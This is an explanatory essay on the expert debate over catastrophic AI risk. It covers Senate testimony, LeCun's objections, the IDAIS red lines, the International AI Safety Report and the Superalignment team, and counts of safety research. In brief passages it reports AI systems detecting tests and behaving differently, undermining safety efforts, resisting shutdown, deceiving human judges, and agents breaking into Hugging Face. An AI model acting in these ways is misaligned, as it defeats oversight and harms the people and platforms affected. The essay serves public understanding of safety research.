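On 25 July 2023 Bengio and Russell testified before a US Senate subcommittee, alongside Dario Amodei of Anthropic. *Senate Hearing 118-108* contains their opening statements. Bengio named four things that governments could influence: who has access to powerful systems, how well aligned those systems are, how capable they are, and how much they can do in the world. He asked for licences and independent audits, much more safety research, and work in secure laboratories, under multilateral oversight, on defences against rogue AI. He wanted spending on these efforts to at least match global spending on making AI more capable.

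Russell described the problem of control as how people can keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. He argued that systems that pursue a fixed objective will pursue it even when people have specified it badly, as King Midas did when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. The problem is worse with language models, he said, because nobody knows what their objectives are. They learn to imitate people and probably absorb human goals in doing so. He asked for a kill switch that must operate if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself, and for mandatory recalls of systems that break the rules.

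He also told the senators that there is no real trade-off between safety and innovation, because AI that harms people is not good AI. That is a fair definition, but testing and licensing still take time and money, which opponents of SB 1047 emphasized a year later.

### LeCun's case against the alarm

LeCun agrees that machines will one day surpass people. He disputes that today's language models are close to doing so, that intelligent machines would want to take over, and that people must solve safety in advance.

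LeCun's first premise is that language models cannot plan and have no adequate model of the world. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each to fit what came before. LeCun described a different design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). One module, the world model, predicts the results of possible actions, another scores those results, and the system chooses the sequence of actions with the best score. He argued in talks in 2023 that if each token has an independent probability e of taking the answer irreversibly off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. For a 500-token answer with an error rate of 1% per token, that is less than 1%.

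The weak point is the claim that errors accumulate "irreversibly". Newer systems check their work, abandon bad attempts and start again, so their errors need not accumulate. AI's success in research mathematics, where one false step can ruin a proof, counts heavily against the strong form of the argument. It is much weaker evidence against LeCun's other complaint, that systems trained mainly on text understand little about the physical world. In any case, the premise concerns when dangerous AI might arrive, and Bengio had said that his concern did not depend on scaling up existing models.

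LeCun's second premise is that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American in 2019 that people seek dominance because they evolved as social primates, and that machines have no such history. Critics usually grant this but reply that a machine pursuing some other goal could still harm people. Russell told LeCun in a public exchange that year that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it couldn't then fetch the coffee. Tegmark made the same point with the West African black rhino, which people drove to extinction not out of hatred but because they had other uses for its habitat and horns. LeCun's evolutionary argument therefore answers the fear that machines will want to dominate people, but it doesn't refute Bengio's fourth step.

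LeCun would address that too, by building guardrails into the objectives. In his design, every action must score well on fixed safety terms as well as on the task, so the system would reject a harmful subgoal. This is a serious proposal, but Russell's problem then applies to the guardrails. Someone still has to specify what counts as harm to people in a form that a very capable system cannot satisfy in some unintended way, and Bengio called this an unsolved research challenge.

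The third premise is that engineers make technology safe by building and improving it. LeCun likes to say that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a jet engine safe, yet jets are now extremely reliable. He told the BBC in June 2023 that "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it". Bengio quoted almost the same words in his FAQ and replied that people may be greedy, malicious or simply mistaken. He recalled that physicists went ahead with the first atomic bomb test despite uncertainty about whether it could ignite the atmosphere. The jet analogy also holds only if engineers can learn from AI failures as they learned from jet crashes. If AI improves gradually, its early failures will probably be small enough for that. Bengio was most afraid of a single algorithmic advance that produced a system far ahead of all others before anyone had tested anything like it.

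LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave Meta at the end of the year, and he founded Advanced Machine Intelligence to build systems based on world models. He remains a professor at New York University, and his views have not changed. Critics can no longer attribute them to Meta's interests, but his new company would benefit if language models fell short of expectations.

### The Munk Debate

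LeCun defended his position in a debate against Bengio and Tegmark in Toronto on 22 June 2023, alongside Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who studies reasoning in people and machines. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023).

The two sides mainly disagreed about who bore the burden of proof. Tegmark and Bengio argued that the stakes were so high that being unable to rule out the danger was reason enough to act. Mitchell replied that the scenarios were speculation and that people had often overestimated AI. LeCun expected engineers to deal with the problems as they arose. The motion set no minimum probability for a threat, so someone who put the risk at 2% could reasonably have voted either way.

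Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, according to the forum post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Munk Debates reports that only 3% changed their opinions, which would make the final vote 64% to 36%, while the blog Global Nerdy puts the opponents' gain at 4%. LeCun and Mitchell won because the contest's rules reward the side that gains votes, but most of the audience still disagreed with them. The voters were members of the public who had bought tickets, so the result does not measure opinion among researchers.

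### The AI ethics critique

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected to the whole debate about catastrophic risk. (Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, is a different person from Melanie Mitchell.) Their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models had called such models "stochastic parrots" because they string words together by probability without reference to meaning. The pause letter cited that paper in its first footnote, and the four responded within days through Gebru's organisation, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

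DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* argued that the harms of "so-called AI" are already here and follow from what people and corporations do. It named exploited workers, data taken on a massive scale, a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrated in a few hands. The statement also argued that the phrase "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do, encourages people to see a mind behind the text, and makes the machine look responsible instead of its builders. It concluded that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

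Tegmark replied that he supported giving more attention to all of the present harms, but that refusing to discuss extinction because of them would be like refusing to discuss an approaching asteroid because it distracts from climate change. But the critics' point was that nobody had seen this danger in the way astronomers can see an asteroid. As evidence, Tegmark cited the finding that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. The figure came from the 2022 AI Impacts survey and was for "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction only as an example. He had a better reply to the point about minds, arguing that someone chased by a heat-seeking missile would take no comfort in knowing that it isn't conscious.

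The claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms can be tested. Bengio believed that such talk had sped up regulation in general, including regulation of present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the effect on the public in 2025, in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about the public, but the critics were at least as concerned about legislators, funders and journalists, who have limited time and money.

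The evidence is mixed on whether warnings about extinction serve AI companies' interests. A chief executive risks little by signing a sentence about extinction, and OpenAI and Google later opposed SB 1047. But Hinton, Bengio and Russell backed the bill against the companies' wishes, so the warning can hardly be just marketing. In their chapter for AAAI, Conitzer and Russell doubted that companies gain much from a story in which their product ends humanity, though they granted that people who think the outcome is inevitable may not respond effectively.

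Conitzer and Russell also called the division between "ethics" and "safety" misleading. A self-driving car that hits pedestrians is unsafe today, and building AI with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would be unethical. Recommendation systems that gradually lead users into conspiracy theories raise both concerns, and the two communities had long campaigned together against autonomous weapons. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the pause letter also cited, argued that AI well below human level could already worsen the risks of nuclear war and climate change, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The subjects overlap, but the two groups still disagree about which problems should get scarce money and attention first, and about whether "digital minds" is a sensible description of the technology.

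### Narayanan and Kapoor: AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, took the possibility of extinction from AI seriously, but argued in a July 2024 essay that estimates of its probability are too unreliable to justify burdensome restrictions. They considered three ways to make such an estimate. Forecasters can count similar events in the past, but AI has never caused an extinction. They can derive a probability from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do from orbits, but no such theory of AI exists. Or they can rely on personal judgement, but nobody can check whether a person's judgement about a unique and unlikely event is reliable.

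The surveys support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the probability estimates are unreliable, because wording strongly affected the answers and forecasters and AI experts differed widely. But the risk could still be high, and a government that decides to do nothing is also relying on a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by favoring policies that help whatever the probability is, such as stronger cybersecurity, over restrictions on who may build powerful models.

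Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) set out what they expected instead. They counted electricity and the internet as "normal", so the term allowed for large effects. They argued that AI methods can be invented quickly, but that developing useful products and getting them adopted is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, since owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work inside them. Regulation and caution slow adoption further in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous. They expected this slow pace to give society time to adapt.

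Narayanan and Kapoor also answered Bengio's fourth step, arguing that a system that followed its instructions with disastrous literalness would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. This argument is persuasive for clumsy systems but less so for a system that behaves well only while people are testing it. Bengio had warned that training AI to please human judges might teach it to deceive them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and reduce.

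Progress in 2026 bears most directly on the claims about ability in "AI as Normal Technology". The paper argued that there are few real-world intellectual tasks at which AI could far surpass people, as it has in chess. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for 167 years, suggests that research mathematics may be one of them. The proof is not evidence about tasks limited by chance, such as predicting elections, which the paper emphasised. It also doesn't test the paper's claim that adoption will be slow, because proving a theorem doesn't require hospitals or factories to reorganise. Whether that claim holds depends on how quickly institutions let AI make real decisions.

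In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said more precisely what would fall outside their thesis. They did so in a joint essay with some of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed, but that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that alignment remains unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. They still disagreed about how soon strong AGI might arrive.

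## What researchers did: joint reports, career moves and published research

From 2023, a fairly small group of senior researchers drafted joint reports or changed jobs, which takes much more effort than signing a letter or answering a survey. They began by writing texts meant to guide governments and funders.

### A research and policy plan in Science

The most prominent of these texts was *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which the journal Science published in May 2024. Its 25 authors included Russell, Dawn Song, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, as well as the economist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The University of Oxford (2024) promoted the paper largely by emphasizing these prominent names, and called Hinton the world's most-cited computer scientist.

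The authors argued that companies were racing to build general systems that act on their own, and that such systems might outperform people in many critical areas within this decade or the next. They added to the familiar worry about badly specified goals by pointing out that training data never cover every situation, so a system may pursue the wrong goals in a new one. People could also lose control by voluntarily handing power to AI systems, because a company or an army that kept human checks on every decision would lose to rivals that didn't. That could happen even if LeCun were right that AI will have no wish to dominate.

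The paper estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety, and it called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The gap between these figures isn't the exact shortfall, because one measures publications and the other budgets, and companies do some safety work that they never publish. Even so, the proposal was meant to change the nature of the field, not just add a few grants.

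They wanted governments to set up expert regulators, protect whistleblowers, require incident reports, and give outside auditors access from the start of a model's development. Developers of the most powerful models would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. They also wanted governments to be ready to license development or halt it. Many of these rules would take effect only when AI reached set levels of ability. This was a sensible way around the dispute over timelines, since someone who expects slow progress should also expect the strictest rules not to apply for years.

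Bengio and colleagues described their work as a "consensus paper", but the consensus was among 25 people who had chosen to write together.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four of those authors, Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, had also started a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists. They convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. In a joint statement (IDAIS 2023), the participants declared that AI might pose an existential risk in the coming decades. They recommended that governments register the most capable models, require independent audits, and define red lines that would trigger the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them. They also asked AI developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety.

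The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, set those lines. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* counted 24 signatories. They included Hinton and, from Chinese industry, the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed that no AI system should:

1. copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
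2. take actions to unduly increase its own power and influence;
3. substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
4. carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
5. consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

Countries would enforce the lines at home, and those that failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to prove that their systems would not cross the lines.

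Some of the lines are easier to apply than others, and the word "unduly" leaves much open to interpretation. The first line allows a company to have AI design its own successors if people approve and take part, although Bengio later objected to the companies' race to do this. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Whether they crossed the fourth line depends on how much damage counts as serious.

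IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice in September 2024, proposed emergency agreements between national safety authorities, safety cases for models above certain thresholds, and research on how states could check each other's claims. The group asked for a "significant fraction" of AI research spending instead of the third it had requested earlier. In Shanghai in July 2025, it repeated its calls for safety assurance, verifiable red lines, and research on systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* noted that earlier statements had placed the danger mostly in the future, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' safety efforts.

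A fifth meeting, in London in 2026, turned to misuse. Its signatories warned that within a year people with little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

These statements are good evidence that concern about loss of control crosses the divide between China and the West. They say little about how common it is on either side, because the organisers chose whom to invite. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) credits such unofficial dialogues with informing later talks between governments. (The ITU is the United Nations agency for telecommunications.)

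### The International AI Safety Report

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the countries represented agreed to support an independent report on the state of the science, and Britain, as host, asked Bengio to lead it, according to the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Each participating government nominated one member of an advisory panel, as did the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The panel gave "technical feedback only", according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), and neither the panel nor the report endorses any form of regulation.

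The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025, with 96 contributing experts. It said experts broadly agreed that existing systems could not cause a loss of human control, but disagreed about the next several years. Some considered it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be so great. The report also distinguished two conditions for loss of control: a system would need the ability to undermine human control, and it would have to use that ability, either because its own goals were faulty or because someone told it to.

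For the 2026 edition, 29 nations and the same three organisations nominated panel members, and more than 100 experts contributed. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) state in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the experts had full discretion over the content. This edition had more observed behaviour to describe. AAP reported in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* that some models could now tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, which weakens the tests that companies and regulators depend on. The trade body techUK highlighted that all three major AI companies had released models with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

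This report comes closer than the other joint texts to describing the range of expert opinion. Many governments had a say in who reviewed it, and its authors could record disagreements instead of finding wording that everyone would sign. It still does not show how many researchers hold each view.

### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on what safety researchers should study. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, who took part as individuals. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, divided the work into three areas:

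- **Risk assessment** measures how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes tests for dangerous abilities, and secure facilities where outsiders can examine a model without being able to steal it.
- **Development** means building systems that are trustworthy from the start, by specifying what a system should do, designing it to do that, and verifying that it does.
- **Control** covers what happens after a system exists, such as monitoring it, intervening when it misbehaves, and preparing society for failures.

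The document leaves out policy and states that technical work is necessary but not sufficient for safety. It also looks for research that competitors could share without giving up much, as Boeing and Airbus do with safety information.

A planning committee wrote the draft and, over several rounds of comments from participants, cut it down to points of broad agreement. This process was bound to produce a consensus because the committee could drop anything participants disputed. Research topics are also easier to agree on than risk, since a researcher who thinks extinction very unlikely can still want better tests and more reliable software.

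*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) had contributors from 13 countries. It moved society's preparations out of "control" and into a separate fourth area because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough.

The Science paper, the dialogues, the international report and the Singapore document involved many of the same people, so they should not be counted as four independent findings. All four founders of the dialogues co-wrote the Science paper, as did six of the eight members of the Singapore planning committee. Bengio, who also co-wrote it, chaired the international report. The texts show that a well-connected group could win over governments, companies and Chinese colleagues, a considerable achievement, but they do not measure opinion in the field.

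### Sutskever, Superalignment and Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's, co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist. In July 2023 OpenAI announced that he and Jan Leike would lead a new team, Superalignment, which aimed within four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that date, a fixed amount that would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more.

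The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run many copies to work on the harder problem of aligning systems smarter than people. An early experiment tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger system. The team used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label examples, then trained GPT-4 on those labels. On language tasks, the resulting model performed roughly as well as GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor but below what GPT-4 could do. OpenAI also offered $10 million in grants for similar research, much of it meant for universities.

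In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, and regretted it within days. He and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote on resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that week, less than a year after announcing it. Fortune then reported that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and never delivered the promised 20%. Leike later led similar work at Anthropic.

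In June 2024 Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said its only goal and product would be a safe superintelligence, and that it would sell nothing before then, so that commercial pressure could not interfere with safety. Investors valued the company at about $32 billion by April 2025. Gross left for Meta that summer, and Sutskever became chief executive. In a November 2025 interview he said he had come to see more value in releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it can do.

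His career is hard to classify. A survey of researchers who moved into safety work would count him, since he left a leading laboratory for a company with "safe" in its name. But he is also trying to build superintelligence, which the Statement on Superintelligence would prohibit until scientists agree that it can be done safely. Investors who fund a superintelligence will eventually want it built, even if they have agreed to wait.

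### LawZero and the academics who moved

Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors to develop the "Scientist AI". He became its scientific director and moved to an advisory role at Mila, the Montreal research institute he had founded. By September 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany had provided CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). This is still little compared with what the leading companies spend.

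Other established academics also took up safety work outside their departments:

- **Anca Dragan** of Berkeley joined Google DeepMind after helping to write the Science paper, and leads its work on AI safety and alignment.
- **David Krueger** of Cambridge served in 2023 as a research director of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute.
- **Jacob Steinhardt** of Berkeley co-founded Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems, in 2024.
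- **Sam Bowman** works at Anthropic while keeping a post at New York University. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists both affiliations for him in 2024 and 2025.

Most of these people were already doing safety research before ChatGPT appeared. Dragan had worked with Russell on a 2017 paper about whether a robot would let people switch it off, Steinhardt had co-written a list of unsolved safety problems in 2021, and Bowman had begun his work at Anthropic. Their moves show that companies, governments and donors were now willing to pay for safety research on a scale that universities could not match. Bengio more clearly changed direction. He has since written that he used to believe what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

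Bengio made that confession in an open letter of October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He argued that safety teams were not slowing a dangerous race, because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main aim of shipping the next model. He accepted that people inside the companies have far more information and resources, and said he did not judge those who stay. He also had jobs to offer at LawZero, which he described as short of time and people.

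Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and explained the move in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Benton argued that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety, and cited the attack on Hugging Face as a sign of worse to come.

The disagreement is about what one more safety researcher achieves inside a company. If that person can change how the next model is trained, leaving gives up a real chance to prevent harm, which outsiders can't easily replace because they need the company's permission to study an unreleased model. If the company would release the same model anyway, the researcher mainly makes the company look more responsible. Leike's experience at OpenAI supports the second view, but he drew a different lesson from it than Bengio did and went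 to another company.

### Counting safety papers

Seventy percent of respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey wanted society to give safety research higher priority. Publications are one way to check whether researchers gave it higher priority in their own work, but the answer depends heavily on the counting method.

The 1–3% figure in the Science paper drew on two projects at Georgetown University. One of them, the Emerging Technology Observatory, found about 30,000 articles on AI safety between 2017 and 2022. The yearly number more than quadrupled over that period, growing by 315%, but safety accounted for only about 2% of AI research. The AI literature as a whole grew much more slowly over those years. According to Stanford's AI Index, it nearly tripled between 2010 and 2022. The share of safety papers therefore probably rose before ChatGPT, from a very low base.

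The main conferences grew so fast after 2022 that a count of papers became a poor guide. NeurIPS accepted 2,672 papers to its main track in 2022 and 5,290 in 2025. The table applies the range from the Science paper to both years, so its figures are illustrative and do not count actual safety papers.

| Assumed share on safety | NeurIPS 2022 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27 | 53 |
| 2% | 53 | 106 |
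| 3% | 80 | 159 |

In every row the number of safety papers doubles while the share stays the same. A researcher at the conference would see twice as many safety posters and might well conclude that the field's priorities had changed. For the share to double from 2% to 4%, NeurIPS would have needed about 212 safety papers in 2025, four times as many as in 2022. A change of definition can also easily outweigh a trend. Someone who used a broad definition in 2022 and a narrow one in 2025 would report a fall from 80 papers to 53.

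Definitions of AI safety research vary widely. The other Georgetown project, by Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya, covered robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Robustness includes work on image classifiers that a few altered pixels can fool, which has little to do with extinction. Reward learning includes training models on human preferences, a technique that safety researchers helped develop and companies now use to make chatbots more useful. The Science paper's list of safety problems includes bias, and the 2026 Singapore document adds sexual abuse images and users' mental health. A count limited to research on loss of control would exclude most of this work and come out far below 2%.

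Conferences have made room for the subject without defining its scope. A new IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning first met in 2023, and AAAI held a special track on AI alignment at its 2025 conference. ICLR asks authors to choose a subject area for each submission. For 2024, one option covered "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy". For 2025, the organisers added "alignment" to the front of that list. This suggests that alignment had become an ordinary topic at a leading venue. However, the category still includes papers on both racial bias in face recognition and models that deceive their trainers, so its growth cannot show which topic attracted more researchers.
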